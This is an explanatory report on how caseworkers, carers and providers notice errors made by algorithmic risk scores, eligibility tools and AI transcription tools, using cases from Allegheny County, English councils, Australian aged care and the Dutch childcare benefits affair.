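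The staff's success is harder to interpret because the fault did not affect calls at random. Fogliato and colleagues could predict from other data how far each score would be off, substantially better than chance. They also compared calls with the same recalculated score, adjusting for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the score on the screen was too low as when it was correct. If the staff had only recognised the error and corrected for it, the odds should have been equal. Most likely, these families were at greater risk than even the correct score indicated. The outcomes support this explanation. After an investigation, the odds that the county would offer services or reopen an old case were about 2.8 times as high for these families. The fault may therefore have mostly affected families whose problems were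 easy to see, and the staff might do worse with a fault that affected less obvious cases.

In this study, a score counted as wrong only if it differed from the one the model would have given with the right records. The study therefore tests whether screeners notice input errors, but it cannot show whether they notice a badly chosen rule. If the model gave too much weight to old convictions, for example, it would have done so in the recalculated scores too.

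The conditions also helped screeners catch wrong scores. They heard the caller themselves and had access to the complete records, and many had learned to make these decisions before there was a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues left open whether people hired later would do as well. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution because the two papers differ. In the fuller analysis, 57 percent of calls were investigated after the tool was introduced, compared with about 45 percent in the first paper. For scores that were too low, however, the results in both papers point in the same direction.

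### What the screeners knew that the model did not

Researchers visited the hotline in July 2021 to find out how staff made such decisions. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes about 37 hours of observation and interviews with nine call screeners and four supervisors. The researchers watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation with the tool, and supervisors make 14 decisions. The sample is small and the software fault had ended long before the visits, but they show what kinds of knowledge the staff used.

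Sometimes staff knew that a fact in the data was misleading. One score seemed high mainly because the record included the child's father. The screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and since nothing else suggested immediate danger, staff overrode the score. Another family had a low score, but the caller described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative. The model had no information about the visit, so staff decided to investigate. A colleague could check either objection in a few minutes.

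In other cases the facts were right but staff disagreed with how the model used them. Each new report about a family tends to raise the score, and screeners had seen parents in custody disputes report each other repeatedly. One said that the score would eventually be high enough to trigger a recommendation to investigate, whatever the report was about. A supervisor gave the example of teenagers who skip school. They could get a high score because of their family's past contact with public services, although truancy does not put a 16-year-old in much danger. GroupLens (2022), in a blog post about the same visits, quotes a worker who dismissed a prison sentence from ten years earlier because it "has nothing to do with what’s going on today."

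It is much harder to tell whether objections of this second kind are correct. An old prison sentence might be irrelevant to this family and still be associated with risk across thousands of families, so both the worker's objection and the model's use of it could have merit. Researchers would have to find out whether screeners who set aside old convictions are usually right to do so.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, examined the combined effect of such disagreements on Black and white children. They calculated what would have happened to the calls from August 2016 to May 2018 if the county had investigated only those scoring 15 or more. It would have investigated 71 percent of the Black children and 51 percent of the white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The staff, who could see the scores but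 did not have to follow them, investigated 61.8 and 52.8 percent, a gap of 9 points. The county later sent corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in an *Extended Analysis*, found that the main results held.

A smaller gap does not prove that staff made fewer mistakes, because accurate decisions would produce unequal rates if Black and white children in the county faced different risks on average, perhaps because of poverty. Staff also departed from the imagined policy in both directions, investigating some Black children whose cases it would have closed and closing the cases of some white children it would have investigated. The study shows that their judgment changed the outcome for many families, but other evidence is needed to show that those changes were improvements.

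Cheng and colleagues found that the AFST predicted the outcomes it was designed to predict better than the staff did. However, the model predicts outcomes over the next two years, whereas screeners mostly assess whether the child is safe now. Suppose a screener closes a call about a safe child despite a high score from the model, and 18 months later, after the mother has relapsed into addiction, the county places the child in foster care. The score looks right in hindsight, but the screener may still have judged the child's immediate safety correctly.

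The decision also influences the outcome, which complicates any such comparison. If the county does not investigate a family, it is less likely to remove the child, whatever the child's situation. For calls where the tool and the staff disagreed, nobody can observe what would have happened after the opposite decision. Cheng and colleagues had to use the outcomes that followed the actual decisions, and they acknowledge that this may distort their estimate of how accurate the tool would have been alone.

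### When workers miss errors or override wrongly

Staff in Allegheny County often overrode the tool. WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* reports that they disagreed with the scores about a third of the time, and Cheng and colleagues calculate that supervisors declined to investigate 21 percent of the children with a mandatory label. These figures show that staff felt able to disagree, but they are little evidence of the quality of the overrides, since a supervisor who closed a fifth of the cases at random would produce a similar rate.

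The county told staff very little about how the tool worked, for fear that they would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted, so some of their ideas about it were mistaken. They learned by guessing scores before running the tool, or by running it with and without a particular relative. According to Kawakami and colleagues, many of their guesses were good. They believed that repeated reports and younger victims raised the score, which was broadly true. But they also believed that more people on a report raised the score, whereas more children lowered it. A screener who thinks a score is too high because there are five children may therefore be wrong about what raised it. One screener told the researchers that the current allegations had no effect, then added some to a case and saw the score rise.

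One supervisor ran the tool several times on the same case and saw the score drop from 14 to 7, although nothing in the entries appeared to have changed. Either a record the supervisor couldn't see had changed or the software had a fault. An unexplained drop like this is a much stronger reason to investigate the tool than a score that seems high, and workers don't need expertise in child protection to notice it.

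Override counts can also understate how often workers notice errors. Some staff told Kawakami and colleagues that they occasionally followed a high score against their own judgment because an analytics team monitored how often they overrode the mandatory label. In the data, such a case looks the same as automation bias, although the screener has detected what she believes is an error and decided that acting on it isn't worth the trouble. To tell the two apart, the county would have to record her opinion separately from the decision, preferably before she sees the score.

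Research on judges gives more reason to be careful about overrides. Fogliato and colleagues cite Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), who studied Maryland cases in which the recommended sentence had been miscalculated. For violent offences, judges became more lenient when the recommendation was mistakenly low, but tended to discount recommendations that were too high. They therefore let through errors that were too low, the kind Allegheny's staff largely corrected. One possible explanation is that people resist the mistakes they most fear having to answer for. A screener dreads leaving a child in danger, while a judge may be more uneasy about an excessive sentence. People calculated the Maryland recommendations, so workers may defer to any official-looking number, whether or not a computer produced it.

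Judges can also add errors. Albright (2019) examined bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges see a prediction of the risk of releasing a defendant. Judges overrode predictions of low or moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which contributed to a wider racial gap in detention after the tool was introduced. If an agency had counted these overrides as reports of wrong scores, it might have concluded that the tool underestimated the risk from Black defendants, even though the pattern came from the judges' decisions. A large number of overrides in the same direction would not have shown that the judges were right.

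People may also override a tool because they have lost confidence in it. In experiments, people who see an algorithm make mistakes often stop relying on it, even when it is still more accurate than they are, a pattern researchers call algorithm aversion. A worker who has just caught a real error may therefore start to question more scores, which would raise both her detection rate and her false-alarm rate. Time pressure and complicated tasks tend to have the opposite effect, making people more likely to accept the tool's output. The same worker could plausibly go from objecting too often to objecting too rarely when her workload increases.

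*Better Together?* (2025) reports a more recent experiment in which giving child-protection workers access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low scores. Without a score, workers may have relied partly on stereotypes to judge how much danger a child was in. A low score may have prompted them to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead. If so, the score corrected errors in the workers' judgment, and some of the objections they would have raised to it would have been mistaken.

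This does not contradict the findings of Cheng and colleagues, who compared staff using the tool with the tool alone. The 2025 experiment compares workers who have a tool with workers who do not. In Allegheny County, the gap between Black and white children was 20 points for the tool alone and 9 points for staff using it. Introducing the tool made a small difference at most to the staff's decisions. Cheng and colleagues put the earlier gap at 11.3 points, while Fogliato and colleagues, who used different data and compared calls involving Black children with all other calls, found a gap of 9 points both before and after. On these figures, the staff reduced the tool's disparities much more than the tool reduced theirs, but the experiment suggests that this could differ in another agency.

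## How social workers and caseworkers find errors in AI-written text

In Allegheny County, researchers could identify wrong scores by recalculating them from the correct records. Nobody can check an AI-written case note about a conversation in a client's home this way, because there is no correct value to compare it with. False sentences in the note are usually as fluent as true ones, and often only the social worker and the client know what they said.

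If 39 of a note's 40 statements are accurate, a reader also has good reason to trust it, so they are less likely to stop at the false one. Omissions are harder to notice because nothing in the text shows that something is missing. The social worker has to remember what the client said without a prompt.

### From the conversation to the official record

An AI transcription tool records a conversation and uses a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to write documents from it. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reports that 85 UK councils use one such tool, Magic Notes.

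Suppose a social worker visits a mother, Ms Cole, whose nine-year-old son keeps missing school. Ms Cole agrees to be recorded, and a phone on the table picks up the conversation while the washing machine runs. She says her brother no longer stays with them. She is exhausted, she says, and some mornings she can't see how she'll get through the day. When the social worker asks about the brother, the boy leaves the room.

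The tool first turns the sound into a transcript. Language models help by filling in gaps where the audio is poor or contains long silences. Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE argues that this makes both plausible text and fabrications more likely (Hilborne, 2026, *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”*). If a washing machine drowns out two words, the transcript might read "my brother stays with us", even if the speaker said something else.

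The language model then condenses the transcript into a summary and suggests actions, following prompts that the council has agreed. It might turn Ms Cole's remark about the mornings into "Ms Cole expressed suicidal thoughts". The social worker receives all this as a draft. Under the procedure in Newcastle City Council's *Magic Notes*, staff can review and edit the transcript and summary, then copy or download them into the council's case management system. The text then becomes part of the official record, and colleagues read it without hearing the conversation.

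| Mistake in Ms Cole's note | Where it arose | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Her brother stays with the family | Transcript | The recording, or the memory of someone who was there |
| She has suicidal thoughts | Summary | The transcript, the recording, or the memory of someone who was there |
| Nothing about the boy leaving the room | Recording, which captured only sound | The memory of someone who was there |

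Comparing the summary with the transcript is the quickest check, but it would catch only the false report of suicidal thoughts. It would miss the mistake about the brother because both documents contain it. The missing detail about the boy may matter most, and American health care has the same problem with missing details. In TechTarget's *AI scribes may miss critical SDOH data*, the nursing researcher Maxim Topaz says that patients often mention social needs quietly, indirectly or in a second language, or don't put them into words.

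### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, published a study of these tools in February 2026. Its researchers worked with 17 councils in England and Scotland from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, presented the findings at a webinar, CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* He said that they had conducted 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used the tools, and the rest with senior managers and with experts from industry and universities. (Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* gives 39 social workers, but Bruff's total includes everyone.)

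Even the most enthusiastic social workers had come across errors. In the most serious example, the tool added an anecdote about someone's suicidal thoughts to the record of a conversation that had not touched on the subject. CARE (2026), a Christian charity, reports that such false warnings have appeared in official records. Bruff said, however, that in this case the social worker removed the anecdote before the record reached the council's system. Other drafts contained misspelt names or the wrong people's names. Some included the weather or somebody's pets when the social worker needed an account of parents' arguments that were distressing a child. One social worker called her tool's language about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

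Anyone can spot gibberish, and a social worker who has just left a family will probably recognise the wrong child's name, although a stranger reading the file might not. Slanted wording is harder to notice. Imogen Parker, an associate director at the institute, warns that social workers may struggle to spot a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries (Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*). Suppose a tool tended to write that men "cannot manage" the stairs and that women "manage with some difficulty". Either phrase might fairly describe one person, so someone would have to compare many notes about men and women with similar needs to see the pattern.

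Social workers varied widely in how much they checked. Some spent two minutes checking the draft for glaring mistakes, then pasted it into the council's system. Others went through it line by line and said this used up all the time they had saved. Parker reports that some spent hours checking.

No interviewee said that errors were getting into their own records, but some had seen possible AI errors in colleagues' work. The people who agreed to be interviewed may have been unusually careful. Some were probably also overconfident, because social workers can't count the mistakes they miss. The study relied on 39 interviews and didn't compare notes with recordings, so it shows that these errors occur but not how often, or what share of them social workers catch.

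A council could measure how often staff catch errors by planting known mistakes in draft notes from recorded practice interviews. It could then count how many of the mistakes staff correct and how many accurate sentences they wrongly change. Staff would have to check the notes under their usual workload, since a social worker who knows she is being tested will probably read more carefully than usual.

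### When the AI gives advice

Some caseworkers also ask an AI system for advice. Staff at Peterborough council built an assistant called Hey Geraldine from the knowledge of an experienced occupational therapist. It has answered over 1,200 questions and saved about 15 minutes each time, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026). If an assistant gives the wrong rule about a benefit or a piece of equipment, the caseworker can look the rule up, whereas she can't look up what Ms Cole said. But she has to suspect the answer first, and these figures don't show how often staff suspected an answer or how often they were right.

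A good experiment would give caseworkers a correct suggestion on some questions, a wrong one on others and none on the rest. Suppose they answer 70 percent of questions correctly without help, 90 percent with a correct suggestion and 40 percent with a wrong one. A correct suggestion then adds 20 percentage points and a wrong one takes away 30, so the assistant would improve their accuracy only if more than 60 percent of its suggestions were correct. If 80 percent were correct, overall accuracy would rise from 70 to 80 percent, but clients whose caseworkers received a wrong suggestion would see their chance of a correct answer fall from 70 to 40 percent.

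### Time saved and time spent checking

Bruff said councils' evaluations of transcription tools tend to measure efficiency more than the quality of the records. Swindon Borough Council's *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services* describes a pilot from April to July 2024 in which 19 social workers and a support officer used Magic Notes in 184 meetings. Administrative time fell by 63 percent. Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool* describes a 20-person trial in which practitioners reported saving around 11 hours a week. Social workers in the Ada Lovelace study reported a wider range of savings, from half the time they spent producing documents to two or three minutes here and there. Part of this difference may reflect how carefully they checked the AI-written text.

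The Swindon figures allow a rough estimate of how much time a thorough check would take. The time needed to write up an assessment fell from 4 hours to 1.5, and the average assessment conversation fell from 90 minutes to 30. If staff were not already playing back the recordings, listening to all 30 minutes would reduce the saving from 2.5 hours to 2. With a 90-minute conversation, the saving would still be an hour. A full check therefore looks practical for a formal assessment, but it would make little sense for a phone call where the tool saves only two minutes.

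In a pilot by Kingston Council, transcripts were more than 96 percent accurate, against a target of 85 percent, according to Coram (2025), a children's charity. If this means that 96 words in every 100 were right, a conversation of 5,000 words would contain about 200 wrong ones. Most would be harmless, but a single wrong word can reverse a finding. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* describes an AI tool that recorded a scan result of "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage, as demyelination. An accurate transcript can also lead to a bad summary. Researchers from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, studied 91 staff in three councils during a 2024 trial of Magic Notes. Community Care reports that staff had to correct inaccuracies and assumptions, which sometimes took a long time.

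Human notes are also an imperfect standard. Topaz and colleagues studied American home health care and found that about half of the problems patients discussed during a visit never reached the record. Parker accepts that AI drafts, used responsibly, may be at least as good as an overworked social worker's own notes. Evaluators could settle this by comparing both kinds of note with recordings of the same conversations.

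### How time pressure and fading memory weaken the check

Social workers who take their own notes can check the AI draft against them, but many users value these tools because they no longer have to write during meetings. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services at Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, told the CELCIS webinar that staff used to interrupt supervision meetings to write down important points and agreed actions. Some staff said this took up 30 to 40 percent of the time in complex meetings. The interruptions were a nuisance, but they gave both people a chance to agree on the wording while they still remembered what was said.

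Without notes, the social worker has to rely on memory, which is much better an hour after the visit than a week later. The draft may also influence what she remembers. If she reads that Ms Cole's brother stays with the family, she may picture him there and forget that Ms Cole said the opposite. She could reduce this risk by writing down five or six main points before she opens the draft.

Faster drafting can help staff find errors by letting them check their notes sooner after a conversation. The Ministry of Justice quotes a probation officer who had ten appointments in one day and, for the first time, finished all the notes before leaving at 8 pm. The officer could presumably remember the appointments better that evening than the next morning. But someone who has had ten conversations may confuse two of them, and may be too tired by 8 pm to notice a false sentence.

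An agency can also leave staff too little time for checking. Morgan said some areas had responded to the time savings by giving social workers more cases, which his council had decided not to do. Members of the public who discussed Magic Notes with the innovation charity Nesta worried that social workers would become complacent and check less over time. This would be a form of automation bias, but it needn't involve laziness, because a social worker who has seen 50 accurate drafts can reasonably expect the next one to be accurate, and may have a family waiting.

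### What councils and the government require

Dumfries and Galloway requires staff to edit every note and take responsibility for it. First-line managers then check that records are personal to the family and don't look AI-generated. This may improve the writing, but a manager who wasn't at the meeting cannot tell whether Ms Cole mentioned suicide. Removing the signs of AI could also make it harder for later readers to know which sentences to question. Elsewhere, some councils have banned the tools from statutory work, and some police forces have banned them from meetings with social workers and children.

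The British government published its first guidance on AI for both children's and adult social care in England on 20 November 2026. The guidance is non-statutory, according to the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026). Isabelle Trowler, the department's chief social worker, said that organisations must take responsibility for governing and supporting the use of AI. That would be a change, because the Ada Lovelace researchers found that social workers accepted full responsibility for the text with little agreement about how to check it.

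Clients seem to care a great deal whether someone checks AI-written text. Meers, Leishman and colleagues tested this for *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (2026), and Jed Meers described their experiment at the webinar. They randomly assigned carers in England to read about a needs assessment in which the social worker took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked the summary, or used the tool with no mention of a check. Ratings of the process dropped sharply when no check was mentioned. With a check, some ratings, including transparency, were higher than for handwritten notes. However, the carers knew only that the social worker had checked the summary, not how thoroughly, and a council could truthfully give clients the same assurance after a two-minute skim.

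### When a mistake stays in the record

Suppose Ms Cole's social worker skims the draft and pastes it into the file. Three months later, a colleague preparing a new assessment reads that the brother lives in the home and that Ms Cole has had suicidal thoughts, and repeats both claims. The next manager may take their appearance in two documents by two professionals as confirmation, although both claims came from the same faulty draft. The government also promotes AI for summarising case notes and searching complex case histories. Even a tool that summarised this file perfectly would copy the mistakes into a third document.

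If the case reaches a family court, Ms Cole may say that she never mentioned suicide. Hilborne reports that some tools delete the audio within 30 days by default, so the recording will probably be gone by then. Lefley calls this "potentially a fatal flaw" in the safeguards, since the court would have no authoritative way to tell a real statement from an invented one. She also sees a risk that a parent who did say something damaging could falsely blame the AI, knowing that nobody can play the recording.

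Courts have long relied on social workers' notes without any recording, but a social worker who writes a note by hand chooses the words herself, and a lawyer can ask her what she heard and why she wrote it down. With an AI draft, she may have to defend a sentence she only skimmed, about a visit she barely remembers, and she might sincerely confirm it because it is in her own record.

Keeping the audio would help, but it would also mean storing intimate conversations from people's homes, often involving children. JUSTICE recognises the limits on data and storage and wants judges, social workers and families to help set the standard. In criminal cases, police and prosecutors already stress the importance of keeping the original audio when AI transcribes it. A recording could prove Ms Cole right about what she said, but someone would still have to find and correct every later document that repeated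 the mistake.

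## What providers and carers can see that assessors cannot

Ms Cole could tell the note was wrong without knowing how the tool had written it, because she remembered the conversation. Carers and providers often notice errors in a similar way. They play no part in the calculation, but they live or work with its result, sometimes for years, whereas an assessor usually spends a few hours with each person.

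Mrs Hale's assessor, for example, may never find out whether Level 3 was enough for her, but her husband will know within weeks. The home-care company will know when its staff can't fit her showers into the budget, and it probably has other Level 3 clients to compare her with. But neither he nor the company has all the information needed to prove an error.

### What a carer learns from one person

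When a person's result changes, a carer is well placed to say whether the need has changed too. Mr Hale knows when his wife began to fall and that he now gets up twice a night to turn her over. An assessor who visits once a year has two assessments to compare, and someone else may have done the earlier one. If her funding fell while her condition stayed the same, Mr Hale could rule out the most ordinary explanation, that she had got better, but not the possibility that last year's award had been too generous.

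Carers also see help that an assessor can easily miss in an interview. *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to the Australian Senate by the Inspector-General of Aged Care, who independently monitors the aged-care system, criticises the algorithm for giving too much weight to physical function before it considers cognition. Someone with dementia may count as independent because she is physically able to shower, even if she can't do it safely without supervision. Her daughter, who checks the water and stands outside the bathroom every morning, knows she needs that help, but the woman herself might sincerely tell an assessor that she showers on her own.

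Some people never become a provider's clients because the system refuses them any support, and a carer may then be the only person who sees the consequences every day. In *Senate Speech*, Senator Paul Scarr quoted a Guardian article about a 77-year-old woman who cared for her 83-year-old husband. She described him as "practically immobile with constant back pain" and said she was not coping, but he got no home support after an assessment with the IAT. She said the assessor and her husband's doctor and specialists were all surprised and disappointed. Statements from those people would be much stronger evidence than her account of their reactions, since each had examined him for a different purpose.

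Hindustan Times reports that families often don't know the reasoning behind a score. Carers typically can't see which answers the assessor entered or how the rule used them, and they don't know whether other people had the same problem. Carers who take on a little more work each month may hardly notice how much they are doing by the end of the year, and may tell the assessor that they are managing. A dated diary of falls, bad nights and hours of help would give a reviewer something to compare with the form.

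### What a provider learns from many clients

A provider can compare cases. If six clients each need two workers to lift them, and one has half the budget of the others, the manager can see this from her own rosters. She usually can't see the coded answers or the weights, and she has no access to other companies' clients. Her clients also aren't a random sample, because they all got some funding and chose her company.

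The Queensland home-care provider Flexi Care asks for a higher care level when a client's needs increase. In February 2026 its general manager, Adrian Morgan, wrote on LinkedIn that 37 percent of these requests had failed, with lower levels recommended instead, according to *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026). He said virtually no reassessments had failed before 1 November 2025.

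He gave the Guardian the same percentage in August. Bridgehead Communications' *Adrian Morgan* quotes him as "confident none of these requests would have been rejected" before November. This differs from the February claim because anyone with the old files can count how many past requests failed, but they would have to judge what the old process would have done with the new ones. Since the percentage had not changed in six months, the August statement may also just repeat the February count.

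Neither report gives the number of requests, and 37 percent could mean 10 failures out of 27 or 370 out of 1,000. With only 27 requests, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 57 percent. Even then, chance would be a poor explanation for the jump, because ten failures in 27 requests would practically never happen if the true rate had stayed at, say, 1 percent.

So something probably changed for Flexi Care's clients around 1 November. The cause is harder to identify, because assessors lost the power to change a level at the same time as eight funding levels replaced four. The assessment form, the IAT, is less likely to be the cause on its own. Egan notes that it replaced an older form on 1 July 2024, so assessors had already used it for 16 months, and according to Morgan, requests kept succeeding during that time.

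The old success rate may have been part of the problem, because a process that grants almost every request does little to separate people who need more care from people who don't, unless providers only ask when the need is obvious. Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms* reports that when the old programme ended, its 293,000 participants had A$4.2 billion unspent, or around A$14,000 each. Some may have had more funding than they needed, but others may have been saving for a crisis or unable to find staff, so the unspent money doesn't show whether the old awards were too high.

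Flexi Care may also have sent in different requests after November, since a scale with eight levels allows smaller steps. And "rejected" could describe both a client who got nothing extra and a client who asked to move up two levels but moved up only one.

To rule these causes out, the company would need a list of every request for perhaps a year before and after the change, with the client's earlier funding in dollars, the amount requested, the result and the reason for it. Someone outside the company could then compare clients with similar needs before and after the change. If clinicians who didn't know the results thought most of the refused clients needed more care, the new refusals would look like errors. Figures from other companies would show whether Flexi Care was unusual. HelloCare (2026) reports that providers noticed more rejected requests after the launch, but gives no numbers.

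A provider can also forecast a new rule's effects before it starts, which is useful because the forecast can later be checked against what happens. KBIA's *Missourians with disabilities and seniors could lose at-home care* (2024) describes a scoring algorithm that Missouri introduced that October for Medicaid home care. Jennifer Gundy, whose centre supported 370 people, estimated that 18 percent of them, or about 67, would lose their care and that most of these would still need it. She had been warning the state for about two years.

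The state's health department also expected people to lose care. It put the number at nearly 8,000 and said the change would direct services to those with greater needs. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about whether the people who lost care could do without it. Researchers could test this by following Gundy's 67 clients for a year and counting their falls, hospital stays and moves to nursing homes.

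### What providers told the Senate

In July 2026, Australian providers gave more detail to a Senate inquiry into Support at Home. Silverchain (2026), the country's third-largest home aged care provider, had more than 8,300 clients in the programme and had requested hundreds of plan reviews. Some requests were for a higher level because the client's needs had grown, but most were for the assessment service to correct a plan that left out something the client needed, such as nursing or physiotherapy. One client, on a pathway for people expected to live about 12 weeks, waited a few weeks for nursing to be added to their plan.

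Silverchain told the senators that, as far as it understood, the algorithm did not choose these services. It asked them to find out how the services were chosen, because neither providers nor older people could see this. If Silverchain is right, most of its plan reviews are evidence of some other fault, so the number of reviews is not a reliable measure of the algorithm's errors.

For another Silverchain client, the problem was the funding level. The man had schizophrenia, heart failure, lung disease and diabetes, and his physical decline meant he would have to leave the hostel where he was staying. He was approved for permanent residential care, but his home-care level was 3 out of 8, where Silverchain had expected 8. His assessment described him as independent with cooking, shopping and cleaning, but also noted that he couldn't lift or carry things. He was also approved for home modifications,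 although he had no home of his own.

These entries fit together badly, and a reader can see that without knowing the formula. The contradiction about lifting suggests that an answer may be wrong. If the answers are right, the rule may give too little weight to a combination of illnesses like his. Silverchain could read the assessment but not follow the calculation, so it couldn't tell whether the problem was in the answers or the rule. Part of the mismatch could also be innocent, since a man might need a place in a nursing home mainly because he has nowhere to live.

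*Support at Home Program Inquiry* (2026), by Ageing Australia, which represents most of the country's aged-care providers, lists needs that its members think the system may miss, including dementia, frailty, rapid decline and exhausted carers. One example is a woman it calls Betty, who has dementia and was already using all of her Level 3 package under the old programme. Her needs grew, but reassessment gave her only slightly more funding and left out the physiotherapy that had helped her stay mobile. Her mobility got worse while a review was under way.

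According to Ageing Australia, Betty's funding arrived 12 months later. The programme was only about nine months old when the association wrote this, so if the 12 months ran from her reassessment, she was reassessed under the earlier arrangements. Her level may still have been too low, but someone would have to check the dates before blaming an algorithm that has been binding only since November 2025.

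Providers choose which cases to send to an inquiry, so their submissions are better evidence of what kinds of error occur than of how often they occur. The Inspector-General of Aged Care doesn't sell care and had heard many similar accounts, but she too relied on "media coverage and anecdotal accounts" when she suggested that the tool was giving inappropriate results. Some of these reports may come from the same few sources. For instance, at least two news outlets published Morgan's 37 percent figure, which comes from one company.

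### The childcare agency in Eindhoven

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, a provider could see the pattern because its clients lost their childcare allowances at the same time. Working parents can claim this allowance, which the tax authority's benefits office pays in advance and settles later. Parents who use a childminder must go through a registered agency, which passes their payments on to the childminder. Ahmet Gökçe ran one of these agencies, Dadim, in Eindhoven.

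In 2014 the benefits office stopped the allowances of a large group of Dadim's client families. Gökçe's wife, the lawyer Eva González Pérez, could see that many families had the same problem, that they all used the same agency and that many had a migrant background. A family that saw only its own letter might have thought it had forgotten a form. González Pérez disputed the decisions with the tax authority and in court, and took the matter to the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Dutch public bodies.

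The families did not know that the tax authority had set up a team in 2013 to find intermediaries who helped people commit fraud. The team suspected the agency, and the benefits office then stopped payments to the agency's clients as a group, before establishing whether any particular family had claimed wrongly.

In *No Power Play but Fair Play* (2017), the National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, examined the treatment of 232 families and called the office's approach disproportionately harsh. He criticised it for stopping payments without enough evidence about the individual families and for taking far too long to handle their objections. His report independently confirmed what González Pérez had seen, but it came three years after the payments stopped. It also covered only the clients of one agency, so it could not show how many other parents had been treated similarly.

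In 2019, a committee led by the former justice minister Piet Hein Donner found institutional bias in the treatment of the Eindhoven families. The following year, it found similar treatment in other fraud investigations. *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary committee, concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and criticised the legislature and the courts as well as the tax authority. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021.

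### What the risk model did, and what officials and the law did

Officials became suspicious of the Eindhoven families' agency and stopped the families' payments, so the common description of the affair as something an algorithm did doesn't fit their case. The benefits office did also use a risk model, trained on earlier applications to score new ones, and staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. The model therefore influenced which parents were scrutinised, but officials decided what those parents were entitled to.

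In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model used Dutch or non-Dutch nationality as one of its indicators, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found unlawful practices that did not depend on the model. The benefits office had kept data on Dutch citizens' second nationalities, and officials had used nationality in their own searches for organised fraud.

The enormous debts had a different cause. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves, and if they couldn't show that they had paid their whole share, the office treated them as having no right to the allowance for that year. A family that received €12,000 and fell €200 short on its own contribution could have to repay all of it. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019, when it ruled that the office could set the allowance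 in proportion to what parents had paid.

Removing nationality from the model would not have changed this rule, so a family that officials picked at random could still have lost €12,000 over a €200 shortfall. Under a proportionate rule, a discriminatory model would still have sent some parents for checks because of their nationality, but a small shortfall would have led to a small debt.

González Pérez could see the pattern partly because officials had targeted an agency, which brought the affected families together. The risk model selected parents one at a time, and they could have used agencies all over the country. An agency with two such clients among several hundred would have had little reason to suspect anything, and it could not have seen the model's indicators.

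### When providers gain from a higher award

González Pérez was married to the owner of an agency that the tax authority suspected of fraud, so an official could easily have discounted what she said. Her interest was a good reason to check her claims, but it had no bearing on whether the tax authority had treated the families fairly. Investigators could examine that using letters, payment records and the dates in the authority's own files.

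Australian home-care providers have a more routine financial interest. They charge their services to the client's budget, so they can usually charge more when a client is assessed at a higher level. If Flexi Care had made 100 requests and the 37 that failed had each cost a client A$10,000 a year, it would have missed up to A$370,000 in annual income. Flexi Care is a not-for-profit, but it still has to pay wages. Ageing Australia and Silverchain also used their submissions to argue against price caps, and Ageing Australia asked the government to reconsider whether subsidies cover the real cost of care.

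However, extra funding becomes income for a provider only if the client spends it, and much of the money in the old programme went unspent. In Ageing Australia's June survey, 62 of 100 providers said that their prices did not cover the full cost of their services. If so, selling more hours at those prices might not help them much, although the survey is also an argument for higher prices. In most of its plan reviews, Silverchain sought permission to add a missing service within the client's existing budget. That could still increase what the company charges, but the financial incentive is much smaller than with a move from Level 3 to Level 8, which is worth about A$56,000 a year.

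A provider's interest can also affect which errors it reports. A company has good reason to complain when a client gets too little and almost none when a client gets too much. Almost all its complaints would be about clients getting too little, even if the algorithm gave too much just as often. The same is probably true of carers. Reports from either group can show that some people get too little, but not that the algorithm is too strict on average.

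The best support for a provider's claim is evidence recorded before anyone asked for more money. A hospital discharge letter or a doctor's note about repeated falls comes from someone who isn't paid from the client's care budget. The provider's own shift notes are less independent, but a note from March that two workers had to lift a client can't have been written to support a request the provider first thought of in June. A reviewer should choose a random sample of clients and ask for each one's records, so that the provider can't send only the most striking cases.

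Some support also comes from critics of providers. According to Head Topics, Senator Penny Allman-Payne, who chaired the inquiry, accused providers of raising prices and the system of rationing care. Her criticism of the system is therefore hard to dismiss as loyalty to the industry. Senators on the inquiry argued that the algorithms frequently underestimated people's needs, though they had no new clinical measurements.

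A carer's account is useful because the carer's interest differs from the provider's. Mr Hale would like more help, but he gains nothing from the company's income. Head Topics reports that clients also pay between 5 and 80 percent of the cost of services such as cleaning and gardening, so the couple have some reason not to ask for hours they don't need. His account is separate evidence only if he formed it himself. If the company's manager tells him that his wife ought to be on Level 5 and he repeats this to a reviewer, the reviewer has heard the same opinion twice. Mr Hale would do better to describe last Tuesday night, when his wife fell in the hall and it took him forty minutes to get her back to bed.

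## The channels open to a worker who disagrees with the system

Mr Hale's memory of last Tuesday night can help his wife only if it reaches someone who can act on it. The same is true of her assessor's doubts about getting Level 3 when he expected Level 5. An agency could let the assessor override the result with his own judgement, correct the answers and run the algorithm again, escalate the case to someone with the power to change it, or call a helpdesk.

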